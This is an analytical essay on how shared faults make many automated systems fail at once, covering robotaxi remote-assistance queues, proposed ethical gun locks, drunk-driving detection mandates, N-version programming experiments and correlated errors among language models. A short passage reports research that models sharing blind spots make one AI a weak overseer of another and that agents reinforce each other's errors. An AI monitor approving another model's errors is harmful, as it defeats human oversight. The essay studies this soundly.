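If a shared failure stops 1,000 cars at once, ten helpers can reach ten cars immediately, but the last car waits more than eight hours. Together the cars wait about 4,100 hours, whereas the same 1,000 calls arriving at 72 an hour would wait about two hours in total. A manager who saw only the first two rows of the table would reasonably conclude that ten helpers are enough. When n cars call at once, the total wait is roughly n²s/2c, where s is the time each call takes and c is the number of helpers. Doubling the number of cars therefore quadruples the total wait, so the square of that number is about the right measure for this kind of harm.

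*Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (Goodall, 2024) applies the formula to a future in which every American car drives itself. If each car needs five minutes of help once per 397 hours of driving, 19,072 remote operators working in shifts could support the whole country. But about 147,000 cars are on the road in Boston at any given moment, and if they all needed help at once, there would be nearly eight cars for every operator in the United States. Boston's proportional share of about 230 operators, even if all were on duty, would need more than two days to give each car five minutes of help.

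Today's operators are in a similar position on a smaller scale. According to Business Day's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), Waymo has about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time, and its cars normally get advice within seconds. With 3,000 cars, that is one assistant for about 43 cars. If every car asked at once and each answer took a minute, the last car would wait about 43 minutes. Waymo had a partial version of this backlog during the San Francisco blackout of December 2025.

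Hiring enough remote operators for the worst day would remove much of the reason for using them. *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023) finds that remote driving pays best when operators switch quickly from an idle vehicle to one that is ready to move, which lets a company employ fewer operators than it has vehicles. Because the savings come from keeping operators busy, they have little time to spare when many vehicles need help at once.

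A large centre needs proportionally less spare staff than a small one when calls are independent, but it doesn't necessarily solve the problem of calls that arrive together. *Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2019) models calls that arrive in batches, with batch size and staff numbers growing together. The backlog jumps with each batch and drains in between, and the jumps don't average out as the system grows. Each batch in the paper comes from a single car that sends many possible situations to remote staff at once, and in that setting remote help is found to be far more efficient than a safety driver in every car. A batch of calls from a whole fleet would be much harder to staff.

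The service time s may also rise during a mass stop. *Automated vehicles* (2026) explains that after a car has made a safe stop, a remote operator has to judge whether to leave it there or move it slowly to the hard shoulder, and that in some cases both options carry an unacceptable risk. The paper concludes that help on site also seems indispensable, and such help is much slower than advice over a network. If a city has 20 tow trucks and each job takes 45 minutes, clearing 1,000 cars takes about 38 hours. The stalled cars can also block streets and slow the trucks, which keeps the streets blocked for longer. If this doubles the time each truck spends in traffic and loading, clearing the cars takes 75 hours.

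Overloading emergency lines can also harm other people, since most callers have nothing to do with the cars. One sleeping passenger can already occupy a fire crew. The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026) describes a man in Los Angeles who woke to find firefighters opening his taxi's door. In San Francisco, responders reported at least 55 cases, later 74, of robotaxis interfering with their work. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) says that none of them definitively led to anyone being hurt, but that they took attention away from actual emergencies. If several hundred passengers called within ten minutes, someone having a heart attack might have to wait behind them.

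When many cars fail at once, mechanics replacing a worn part must visit every car, so their queue grows like the other queues, but engineers need to correct a shared program only once.

### Where the claim is weaker

Some failures do the same total harm spread over time as they do all at once. If a flaw makes a thousand cars crash and kills each driver instantly, a thousand people die whether the crashes happen on one morning or over three years, because no ambulance could have saved them.

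Harm also depends on what a faulty device does. *Compromised ACC vehicles can degrade current mixed-autonomy traffic performance* (2021) simulated an attack on cars with adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the car in front. The attacked cars drove badly but kept moving. Even when they made up 4 per cent of traffic on a heavily congested motorway, the number of vehicles getting through fell by only 3 per cent.

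When devices work separately, a fault in one may have little effect on the others. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a training run with 96 robots in which a fault event occurred about every 22 minutes. After a typical event the fleet still completed 99 per cent as many tasks as before, and it lost only 1.3 per cent of its working time to faults. Faults would do much more harm if each one stopped every robot. At the same fault rate per robot, a fleet of 1,024 would have a fault about every two minutes. If each fault forced a two-minute restart of the whole fleet, the robots would work about half the time. With ten-minute restarts, they would work about 17 per cent of the time.

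For traffic, the square is a poor guide to harm outside the middle range. At the upper end, harm can level off. In Vivek's Boston model, disabling more than 5 per cent of junctions doesn't make the jam spread any faster, because traffic across the city is already coming to a standstill. Four separate days with 5 per cent of junctions disabled could then be worse than one day with 20 per cent. Losses don't always accelerate at the lower end either. *Robustness assessment of urban road networks* (2025) found that removing junctions can improve the efficiency of nearby streets.

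A common cause can also make the helpers' work easier. If a thousand cars stop because their map shows one road closure incorrectly, staff can correct the map once instead of handling each call separately. This works only if they recognise that the calls have the same cause and the cars can still receive the correction.

People also notice a simultaneous failure quickly. A latent shared defect is easier to miss, and airlines kept flying the 737 MAX for months after its first crash. If a dozen aircraft had shown the fault in one afternoon, airlines would surely have grounded the rest by evening, though perhaps after more deaths than the two crashes caused. Digital Citizen's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Sparks New Questions About Robotaxi Reliability in Emergencies* reports that Waymo paused its service across the city as conditions worsened during the San Francisco blackout. An early halt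 helps most when the failures spread over hours and the remaining cars can finish their trips and park. If halting the service means stopping every car where it is, the operator adds to the blockage.

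## Guns and cars that decide whether a person may use them

Some automated safety systems act before any harm has begun, by blocking a person from firing a gun or starting a car. In *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More*, Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021) propose software that would lock a gun whenever firing it would be unethical. They call the idea "blue-sky" and support it with two small simulations.

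The main example is an alternative history of the mass shooting at a Walmart in El Paso, Texas. In this version, the software already has information that there is a rifle in the gunman's car. When he tries to use it in the car park, the software rules out self-defence and locks it. The police arrive after receiving a warning. If the man carries on with a knife, the officers can shoot him, because similar software in their guns classifies killing him to save bystanders as permissible. The attacker and the police would therefore both depend on a program's assessment of the same scene.

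### What the program has to prove

The researchers write ethical principles in a formal logic, which has symbols for what a person knows, believes, wants, intends and ought to do. A program called ShadowProver then tries to build a proof from those principles and a description of the situation. One attraction is that an inspector can read each step that led to a lock.

Bringsjord and his co-authors base the first principle on the idea that killing is wrong because it cuts off the victim's chance of reaching any future goal. To make this usable, they define preventing someone from reaching a goal as knowing that the person wants the goal and intends to act on it, knowing that a certain action would block it, and then performing that action. Firing is forbidden if it would prevent somebody from reaching a goal in this sense, unless an exception applies.

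The exception is the doctrine of double effect, a traditional principle that philosophers have used to justify self-defence and some killing in war. An action with both good and bad effects satisfies it when:

1. The action is not of a forbidden kind.
2. Its good effects outweigh its bad ones by more than some set amount.
3. The person intends the good effects and none of the bad ones.
4. The bad effects are not the means of achieving the good ones.
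5. The person would rather not be in a situation that calls for the action.

The fifth clause is hard to put into logic because it concerns what someone would prefer if things were different, and the researchers leave that work for later.

In the first simulation, a gunman tries to shoot an innocent person, and ShadowProver takes less than a second on an Apple laptop to prove that the gun must lock. In the second, someone shoots an attacker to save four law enforcement officers, and the program takes about three seconds to prove that the gun must not lock. The researchers had not optimised the code, so a product could presumably be faster. It would need to be faster, because a person running at five metres a second covers 15 metres in three seconds.

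The simulations are reasonable evidence that software can carry out the reasoning, but they don't test whether it can establish the facts it reasons from. Bringsjord and colleagues accept that a guarding program must be able to learn what a person intends. Their logic needs those intentions as premises, however, and the software in a real gun would have to infer them from sensor data. For example, a man pointing a pistol at a stranger in a car park may be attempting murder or defending himself against it.

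In the first simulation, the program locks the gun if it proves that shooting is forbidden and cannot prove that an exception applies. The first proof is likely to be easy whenever someone aims at a person, so whether the gun locks depends almost entirely on the second. If the sensors miss a fact needed to prove an exception, the gun locks even when the exception applies.

The second clause shows how much can depend on one shared setting. If every life counts equally, killing one attacker to save four officers is a net gain of three lives. A woman alone at home who shoots the man attacking her saves one life and ends one, so the net gain is zero and her gun locks. A designer could avoid this by giving an innocent person's life more weight than an attacker's, but somebody has to choose the weights. If every gun uses the same ones, a bad choice puts the same hidden defect in all of them, and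 each victim discovers it separately.

### The objections the proposal answers

The researchers want guns to follow ethics and not just the law, so that the software behaves ethically even where local laws are very different from standard Western ethics. They say their logic can handle legal rules too.

Another objection is that outlaw manufacturers would sell guns without the software. The attackers at the magazine *Charlie Hebdo* in Paris, for instance, used rifles bought legally in Slovakia, modified and smuggled into France. The proposed answer is that guarding software need not be inside the gun, because other systems in a city full of sensors could notice the men travelling with their weapons and find a way to stop them. This may help with smuggled rifles, but it also makes the shared system much larger, so a fault in the city's sensors could affect many decisions at once.

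The other objection is that hackers would remove the software. Bringsjord and his co-authors would build the ethical rules into hardware that nobody can alter, though they admit that the problem needs longer discussion. Such hardware would protect the rules from faulty updates as well as from hackers, but it would also prevent quick corrections. If the self-defence rule turned out to be wrong, the manufacturer would have to replace a part in every gun.

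Neither answer deals with the possibility that one error could disarm or arm everybody at once, which is the main difference between this lock and an ordinary safety catch. The omission doesn't invalidate a short, speculative paper.

### Smart guns

The smart guns that companies have built check only who is holding the gun, using a fingerprint, a face or a radio signal from something the owner wears. They don't check what the person is using the gun for, so an owner can still use it to commit murder.

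Even this simpler lock has met resistance over reliability. Gun owners worry that it will fail during a break-in, and police officers worry about a shoot-out. In 2016 the National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the US Justice Department, published specifications for police pistols with such locks. They require the pistol to remain able to fire if the lock malfunctions. This is nearly the opposite of the rule in the first simulation, where the gun stays locked unless the program can prove an exception.

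In 2017, a hacker known as Plore tested the Armatix iP1, a pistol meant to fire only when its owner's special watch was nearby. He found that someone without the watch could fire it by holding cheap magnets against it, and that a radio transmitter could stop it from firing for its owner. Either trick would probably work on other pistols of the same model.

### Cars that refuse drunk drivers

Bringsjord and his co-authors extend their idea to driving. They say that software could "today" shut down a car whose driver is drunk, with no need to wait for self-driving cars. Drunk driving killed more than 10,000 people in the United States in 2017.

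In 2021, Congress passed a law ordering the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, to require technology in new cars that can "prevent or limit" driving when it detects impairment. The technology must be passive, meaning the driver doesn't have to do anything such as blow into a tube. It may measure alcohol directly, judge impairment from how the person drives, or do both.

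The deadline for a final rule was November 2024, with a possible extension of up to three years. NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), a February report to Congress, gives no date for the rule. It supports the aim, and reports that 12,429 people died in 2023 in crashes involving a driver over the legal alcohol limit, about 30 per cent of all road deaths. But the agency knows of no product that detects drunk drivers both passively and accurately. Breath and touch sensors are still in development, and most camera systems in cars monitor for drowsiness or inattention.

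Americans make an estimated 227 billion driving trips a year. NHTSA says in its report that even at 99.9 per cent accuracy, the technology could make millions to tens of millions of errors a year, counting both sober drivers it stops and drunk drivers it lets through. That range looks low, since 0.1 per cent of 227 billion is 227 million, and the report does not explain the difference. NHTSA knows of no technology claimed to be anywhere near 99.9 per cent accurate.

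Carmakers have made a similar argument. Their trade association warned that if the technology wrongly stopped one trip in 10,000, "thousands" of sober drivers could have trouble each day (Carrier Management, 2026). If every car had the technology, the number would be about 62,000 a day.

Supporters dispute that the technology is so far away. Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD), a campaign group, calls the law the most important in its history. MADD's *HALT Drunk Driving Law* says the technology already exists and would save more than 10,000 lives a year, a figure from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that car insurers fund. It cites Seeing Machines, a supplier that announced alcohol detection for its driver-watching cameras in 2025, and Smart Eye, whose system is due in two Japanese models in 2028.

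MADD also has evidence from ignition interlocks, breathalysers that many convicted drunk drivers must use before their cars will start. MADD's *In-Car Breathalyzers Prevented 5.7 Million Drunk Driving Attempts Since 2006* (2026) reports the total. NHTSA agrees that these devices work for people with a conviction. But interlocks require the driver to blow into them, unlike passive systems. Their users also presumably try to drive drunk much more often than drivers in general, so a larger share of the stops will be justified.

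The two sides partly mean different things by "ready". Several companies can show a system that detects some drunk drivers, which is enough to support MADD's claim that the technology exists. A regulator that plans to put the system in every new car also needs to know how often it blocks sober drivers, which small trials can't establish. Eichelberger, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Is in-vehicle technology better than humans at identifying alcohol impairment*, compared eye measurements from a camera with police officers' judgements while 36 adults drove a simulator, once sober and four times after drinking. Even if a system made no mistakes on 36 sober drives, its true rate of wrongful blocks could still be as high as about 8 per cent. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take roughly 3,000 sober drives without a mistake.

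The law also has political opponents, who call the device a "kill switch" that would let the government control people's cars. MADD (2026) says this is false. The House of Representatives voted 268 to 164 in January 2026 against removing the law's funding. Roy (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-27*, and Burlison (2026) later proposed repealing the law. The Blaze's *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (2026), a critical opinion column from 24 October, reports that the law still stands but that NHTSA has not formally proposed a rule. According to Carrier Management, even supporters expect no decision before 2027, and carmakers would then have two or three years to comply. Cars would therefore have to meet the standard in about 2029 at the earliest.

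### What 99.9 per cent accuracy means

When the thing a system looks for is rare, the system can be right 99.9 per cent of the time and still be wrong in most of the cases where it blocks someone.

Suppose impaired drivers make 10,000 of a million attempts to start a car, and sober drivers make the other 990,000. If the system judges 99.9 per cent of each group's attempts correctly, it blocks 9,990 attempts by impaired drivers and lets 10 through. It also blocks 990 attempts by sober drivers, so 9 per cent of its 10,980 blocks are wrong.

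In general, let b be the share of attempts that the system ought to stop, d the chance that it stops one of those, and f the chance that it stops an attempt it should allow. Then:

Share of blocks that are wrong = (1 − b)f / [(1 − b)f + bd]

The table applies this to the example above, to the figures in NHTSA's report and to an invented case involving guns, each with 99.9 per cent accuracy in both directions.

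| Case | Attempts | Attempts to stop | Wrongful blocks | Wrongful passes | Share of blocks that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car starts, 1% impaired | 1 million | 10,000 | 990 | 10 | 9% |
| US driving trips in a year | 227 billion | 127 million | 227 million | 127,000 | 64% |
| Attempts to fire a gun | 1 billion | 1,000 | 1 million | 1 | 99.9% |

The second row uses an official estimate of 127 million episodes of drunk driving in 2020, which NHTSA cites. By that estimate, about one trip in 1,800 is drunk, and nearly two thirds of the blocks stop sober people. If the estimate misses many drunk trips, the share of blocks that stop sober people is lower.

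In the third row, almost every lock is a mistake. For only half of the locks to be mistakes, the gun would have to lock wrongly just once in about a million legitimate attempts.

Despite these percentages, the systems could do more good than harm. If cars wrongly stopped 227 million trips a year and saved 10,000 lives, they would wrongly stop about 22,700 trips for each life saved. If each stop delayed the driver by ten minutes while the car tested again, the delays would total about five months per life saved, which many people would consider worthwhile. The comparison changes if the car won't start until the next morning, or if some drivers are taking a child to hospital.

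With guns, most wrongful locks would happen at shooting ranges or on hunting trips, where they would be annoying but rarely dangerous. If one legitimate attempt in 10,000 were to save a life, about 100 of the table's million wrongful locks would block a life-saving use, while the system would stop 999 malicious attempts. The lock still looks worthwhile on these invented numbers. But accuracy would probably be lower than 99.9 per cent in self-defence, because a person defending herself does much the same thing as a murderer, and the program has to tell them apart by their intentions. If accuracy were 90 per cent in those cases, 10,000 people would find their guns locked when they needed them to save a life.

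All this arithmetic shows scale, not correlation, since the table would be the same whether the errors had one cause or many.

### When one mistake reaches everyone

An error rate of 0.1 per cent could mean that cars wrongly refuse one trip in a thousand throughout the year, or that every car in the country refuses to start for about nine hours and works perfectly the rest of the time. If trips were spread evenly over the year, the number of wrongful blocks would be about the same. When errors are scattered, a blocked driver can ask a neighbour for a lift. When every car fails at once, the neighbour's car won't start either, nor will an ambulance unless it is exempt.

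A faulty software update could make alcohol detection fail in many cars at once. Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD) says that adding alcohol detection to existing driver cameras could require only an over-the-air update, costing as little as a few dollars a car, while the breath sensor would cost $150 to $200 at first. The cheaper option would spread the benefit faster, but it would also let one company change the alcohol check in a large number of cars overnight.

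Many cars could also fail at once without an update, if they all misread the same situation. Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman who opposes the law, imagines a mother who swerves in a snowstorm to avoid a neighbour's pet, and whose car classifies her as impaired and shuts down. The same storm would make many other drivers swerve. If cars detected impairment partly from swerving, they could wrongly flag thousands of sober drivers across a region in the same hour. Many of those cars would already be moving, and NHTSA warns that stopping a car in its lane may have serious unintended consequences.

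Drivers with ignition interlocks have already experienced a milder version of this. Intoxalock, an Iowa company, suffered a cyberattack on 14 March 2026 and could not calibrate its devices. Some drivers in Connecticut need a calibration every 25 to 30 days to keep using their cars (CT Mirror, 2026). If a calibration came due during the outage, the car might not start even if the driver was sober. Intoxalock estimated that this deadline fell during the outage for 7 to 10 per cent of its 6,000 customers in the state, or about 420 to 600 people. The company says it has 150,000 daily users nationally (Slashdot, *Cyberattack on a Car Breathalyzer Firm Leaves Drivers Stuck*).

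This was a shared failure, but it didn't stop everyone at once, because the calibration dates were spread over the month. A month-long outage would have reached nearly everyone. On 18 March the company set up a 10-day extension for affected customers, and by 22 March it had resumed normal service. It would not have had this time to respond if the devices had needed to check with the company before every trip.

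Suppose that most new guns in a region, including those of the police, have the lock that Bringsjord and his co-authors propose, and that its software uses the city's sensors to infer what people intend. During a large attack, smoke blocks the cameras' view, or an update has left the software unable to recognise a new police uniform. The software can still prove that shooting somebody would end that person's goals, but it can't prove that an exception applies, so the officers' guns lock. The attackers' guns may lock too if they have the same software, but attackers with older rifles or knives would face police who can't shoot.

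A low error rate for each gun gives little protection against several guns locking at once. Suppose that four officers are at the scene and each gun has a one in 1,000 chance of locking wrongly. If the guns fail independently, the chance that all four lock is one in a trillion. If 1 per cent of wrongful locks come from a fault that all the guns share, the chance is about one in 100,000, which is ten million times higher. Officers who train in pairs or teams so that one can cover for another would lose that protection when the fault was shared.

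The opposite fault, in which every lock opens, might be less serious. Guns that allow every shot are like the guns people have now, and cars that let anyone drive are like most cars on the road. People would be worse off than today mainly if they had dropped other precautions, such as keeping a gun in a safe, because they trusted the lock. This is a reason to design such devices to fail open, as the National Institute of Justice asked for police pistols, at least when the device can detect a malfunction. Failing open doesn't help when the software runs normally but produces the wrong answer.

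### Manual override

The simplest remedy for a wrongful block is a button that lets the person go ahead anyway, but drunk drivers could press it too. The Blaze asks whether a sober driver could override a false reading, and no rule yet answers this.

In the example of a million starts, suppose every wrongly blocked sober driver uses the override, and so does one in five of the blocked drunk drivers. Then 990 sober drivers and about 2,000 drunk ones use it, so two thirds of its users are drunk. The system still keeps about 80 per cent of drunk drivers off the road, compared with 99.9 per cent without the override. At the lower rate of drunk driving in NHTSA's figures, only about 10 per cent of overrides would be by drunk drivers, which makes the case for allowing an override stronger.

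A carmaker could discourage misuse by recording each override, so that a drunk driver who crashed afterwards would face a heavier penalty. This might well deter some people, but it conflicts with a promise supporters have made to win acceptance for the law. MADD says the technology does not rely on collecting or storing driving data, and that MADD rejects any system that gives information to the police. The carmaker could instead let the driver continue at low speed. The law seems to permit this, since it covers technology that can "prevent or limit" driving. This would at least let a sober driver get home, and would probably reduce the damage done by a drunk one.

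The company could also keep control of the override and release cars when drivers call. It could refuse callers who sound drunk, but in a mass failure it would face the same long queue as any remote helper. Releasing every affected car at once would then be better, much as Intoxalock extended its deadlines. That would let drunk people drive for a few hours, but the roads would be no more dangerous than they are without the technology.

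Overrides are harder to design for guns than for cars. A smart gun that checks identity mainly guards against thieves and children, so the owner can safely hold an override code. But if a gun judges purpose, the owner may be the person it is meant to stop, and an override that the owner controls would defeat the lock in those cases. Adding a delay to discourage misuse would make the override useless in an emergency. Bringsjord and his co-authors do not include an override.

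Police could have an override that civilians lack. But an officer who intended murder could use it too, and if all police guns accepted the same code, anyone who stole that code could unlock them all. Giving each gun its own code would limit the damage from a theft. The override would also have to work without the network and software that run the lock, because a dispatcher couldn't unlock guns remotely if a fault had cut the connection.

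## Whether different systems fail separately

Using several different programs can reduce the risk that one fault locks every gun or stops every car, but only if the programs fail on different occasions. A manufacturer can put several programs in each device and have the device follow the majority, or competing manufacturers can each supply some of the devices. Engineers have argued since the 1980s about how independently such programs fail.

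### Twenty-seven programs for one task

In N-version programming, separate teams write programs from the same specification, the programs run side by side, and the system acts on the majority's answer. Its advocates expected these programs to fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), using a task similar to that of the gun locks above. Each program read simulated radar data and determined whether to unlock the launch button of an anti-missile system.

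Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine programs and students at the University of California, Irvine, wrote eighteen, under instructions not to discuss the project. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not filter out the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program. If an unusual radar reading turns up every ten minutes, a million cases correspond to about twenty years of use.

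Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average program failed in about 700 of the million cases. If the programs had failed independently at those rates, two or more would have failed together in about 126 cases. This happened in 1,255 cases, about ten times as many, and in two of them eight programs failed at once.

Having programmers at two different universities did little to prevent shared failures. One Virginia program and one Irvine program failed together 325 times, and in the preliminary analysis every shared fault involved both universities. Some of the mistakes were easy to make. The programs had to work out whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group, who had worked at the Jet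 Propulsion Laboratory, made several of the same mistakes as the others.

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and several of his former students rejected the result. They blamed a "casual programming process", argued that a more rigorous one would have removed most of the faults, and reported that they had found few identical faults in their own experiments.

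Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that counting identical faults is the wrong test, because two programs can fail on the same input through different mistakes and still make the vote go wrong. They found no evidence that the UCLA group had tested for independence. They also pointed to a NASA follow-up, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, which produced 20 programs through a process much like the one the critics recommended. Those programs did not fail independently either, and John Kelly, one of the critics, was on the follow-up study's team.

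Voting still removed most of the failures. By the counts in the original paper, three programs taking a majority vote failed about 37 times in a million on average, compared with about 700 for a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the majority vote would have failed about once in a million, so an engineer who assumed independence would have underestimated the failure rate by a factor of more than thirty.

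### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already worked out why this happens. Imagine all the programs that programmers might write for a task. For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of those programs that fail on it. A randomly chosen program fails on a random input with probability equal to the average of θ. Two programs chosen separately both fail on input x with probability θ(x)², so over all inputs:

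Chance that both fail = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term on the right is the probability that both programs would fail if their failures were independent. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise the two programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even if their programmers had no contact.

For cars, a hard input might be a pedestrian in front of a low sun, or a police officer waving traffic through a red light. In each row of the table, a single program fails on 1,000 inputs in a million, and only on hard ones.

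| Inputs that are hard | Share of programs that fail on a hard input | Joint failures of two programs, per million | Failures of a three-program vote, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, equally | 0.1% | 1 | 3 |
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 100 | 280 |
| 1 in 500 | 50% | 500 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 900 | 90% | 900 | 1,080 |

Voting gives no benefit in the third row and does slight harm in the fourth, because the majority is usually wrong on a hard input. In the last three rows, the correlation between two programs is almost exactly the percentage in the second column.

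Littlewood and Miller's *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989) extends the model to programs that come from deliberately different methods. If method A has difficulties θ_A and method B has difficulties θ_B, then:

Chance that both fail = (average of θ_A)(average of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods, and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. If each method has the difficulties in the table's second row, but different inputs are hard for each, the two programs never fail together, which is better than independence. A car that combines a camera with radar might get some of this benefit, since darkness impairs a camera much more than a radar. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* adds that when the covariance isn't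 negative, which seems more likely, Eckhardt and Lee's result is still the worst case.

It is hard to prove that the covariance between two systems' failures is small. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for extremely reliable software. Suppose two programs each fail on one input in 100,000. If their failures are independent, both programs fail on the same input once in ten billion inputs. With a correlation of only 0.001, they fail together about a hundred times as often, but a test with ten million inputs would probably show no joint failure in either case.

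### Programs written by AI

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. They gave the original specification to 69 combinations of coding tool, language model and programming language. Forty-eight of the programs passed the 200 acceptance tests and were then run on a million random test cases.

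Two or more programs failed together in 429 cases, 3.7 times the roughly 115 expected if they failed independently. For the students' programs, the ratio was ten. Voting helped the agents' programs much less than the students', even though the lower ratio might suggest that the agents' programs were more diverse. Groups of three averaged 131 failures, against 387 for single programs, a threefold improvement compared with nineteenfold for the students' programs.

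The likely explanation is the number of programs that failed together. In 1986, when at least two programs failed on the same test case, an average of three of the 27 did. The averages for the AI-written programs imply that about a third of the 48 typically failed on such a case. A count of coincident failures treats a case the same whether two programs fail on it or sixteen.

The errors overlapped across programming languages and coding tools. Ron and colleagues trace most of them to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, whereas Knight and Leveson thought that ambiguity had caused none of the common faults they examined. The disagreement matters in practice because a clearer specification could prevent shared misreadings but not errors caused by a poor grasp of geometry.

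Ron and colleagues are still optimistic about the method. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 had no failures, and AI has made extra versions cheap to produce. But a developer who picked three programs at random would have had about a one in three chance of getting a group that failed. Checking that the programs look different wouldn't rule out shared failures. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) points out that research on AI-written code has mostly measured correctness, quality and differences in form or meaning, none of which shows whether programs fail independently.

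### Correlated errors among language models

Overall agreement is a poor measure of whether AI models make the same errors. Two models that are each right 99 per cent of the time agree on at least 98 per cent of questions, even if their errors are unrelated. Researchers therefore look at the questions that models get wrong.

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) summarises two such studies from 2025. In one, Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models and found roughly 60 per cent agreement on incorrect answers, which they linked to shared architectures. Two models picking wrong answers at random on a four-option question would agree a third of the time. Such agreement is especially bad for a vote, because models that share a wrong answer can outvote one that is right.

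Goel and colleagues found that this agreement increases with capability, and warned that it undermines the use of one model to oversee another. If both models have the same blind spot, the overseer will approve the other model's errors there. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) also describe conformity bias, in which AI agents reinforce one another's errors instead of evaluating them independently. A safety monitor in a car would probably be more useful if it worked from the sensor data rather than from the main program's description of the road.

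Ross and colleagues ran their own trading experiment, in which seven models each responded to 64 market scenarios. They removed the part of each model's trades explained by the gap between the share's price and its true value, then measured how closely the remainders matched for each pair of models.

More capable pairs of models matched more closely, and coming from the same company made no significant difference. Capability and company together accounted for about half of the variation between pairs. Averaging any number of these models could not reduce the variance of the remaining behaviour below roughly half that of a single model.

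The evidence is limited. The 21 pairs came from only seven models, so each model appears in six pairs, and several of the models were small or old. A sample this small could easily miss a real effect of coming from the same company. The remaining behaviour can also include sensible responses to price trends, so not all of it is error.

In a simulated market, replacing random traders with AI agents brought prices closer to the true value, so similar behaviour helped when the agents had good information. The researchers then gave every agent commentary claiming that the stated value was 25 to 30 per cent too high. When AI agents made up the whole market, the average pricing error rose to five to seven times its level with random traders alone. But each of these markets used copies of a single model, so the result concerns shared bad information and doesn't show that different models fail together.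 A false report of a road closure sent to cars from several manufacturers would also be shared bad information.

None of these experiments tested driving software or a device that blocks people, and Ross and colleagues call it an open question whether their results hold outside finance. Failures may be less correlated among cars, because driving companies can collect their own data with different sensors, while language models learn from much the same text. But all cars face the same weather and road signs, and Eckhardt and Lee's argument requires only that some situations are harder than others. Phantom braking in cars from many manufacturers fits that argument, though it doesn't prove a common cause.

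A joint failure in these experiments also means failure on the same input, not at the same moment. If two companies' driving programs both mishandle the same rare kind of junction, they share a defect, but it causes simultaneous failures only when many cars meet the same difficulty at once, as in a snowstorm.

### Training different models on the same data

*Monoculture Robust Learning* examines whether a developer with one dataset can train several models that rarely all make the same mistake. The answer depends on what causes the mistakes.

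Some shared failures come from gaps in the training data. If a vehicle of an unusual shape appears in one example in 10,000 on average, a dataset of 10,000 randomly chosen examples has a 37 per cent chance of containing no such vehicle. Every model trained on that dataset may then fail to recognise one. Reducing the chance of a gap to below 1 per cent takes about 4.6 times as much data.

Other mistakes come from chance in the training process, such as the random numbers that a model starts from. Retraining on the same data with new random numbers can help avoid these mistakes. The paper proves this for stable algorithms, which usually give the same answer on a given case when the dataset changes but the random numbers stay the same. Because the choice of dataset hardly affects their answers, most of their errors must come from unlucky random numbers, and new random numbers will often avoid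 them.

For example, suppose a model has a 5 per cent chance of getting a particular case wrong, and changing the dataset changes its answer at most 1 per cent of the time. If three models are trained on the same dataset, then by the paper's formula the chance that all three get the case wrong is at most 0.8 per cent for at least 90 per cent of datasets. Training each model on its own independent dataset of the same size would reduce that chance to about 0.01 per cent.

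Stable training needs a lot of data, and the paper concludes that dividing a large dataset among the models is usually more efficient. The results are theoretical and concern yes-or-no decisions. For a carmaker, they suggest that a second model trained on roads missing from the first model's data is more useful than ten models trained on the same recordings.

### What the hiring debate adds

Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that a more accurate shared algorithm can make decisions worse overall. In a simple example, two firms each hire one of three candidates, one of whom is outstanding, and chance decides which firm goes first. A human recruiter ranks the candidates correctly half the time and otherwise puts them in random order. An algorithm gives both firms the same ranking, which is correct 70 per cent of the time and otherwise random.

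If both firms use the algorithm, they both miss the outstanding candidate 10 per cent of the time, when the algorithm is guessing and ranks that person last. If each uses its own recruiter, the first firm misses the candidate a third of the time, and when it does, the second firm also misses a quarter of the time. Both therefore miss the candidate in only 8.3 per cent of cases, even though the recruiters are less accurate than the algorithm. Yet each firm improves its own chances of hiring the candidate by switching to the algorithm, whatever the other does.

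Recruiters who judge candidates differently do better because a second firm may recognize a good candidate whom the first overlooked. A car gains the same advantage if a separate monitor checks the main program's view of the road, but two cars on different roads don't, because neither program can correct the other's mistake. The incentive to choose the most accurate program available probably carries over from hiring to cars more directly. A carmaker that does so has little reason to consider the extra harm if everyone else's cars fail on the same day.

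Hedden and Raghavan's argument that monoculture shuts no more people out of jobs assumes that the number of jobs is fixed. They acknowledge that the result would differ if every firm hired anyone who scored above a set threshold. Several algorithms would then give a person several chances to pass, but only because there would be more jobs. Safety resembles the threshold case, because a gun that locks wrongly doesn't cause another to unlock.

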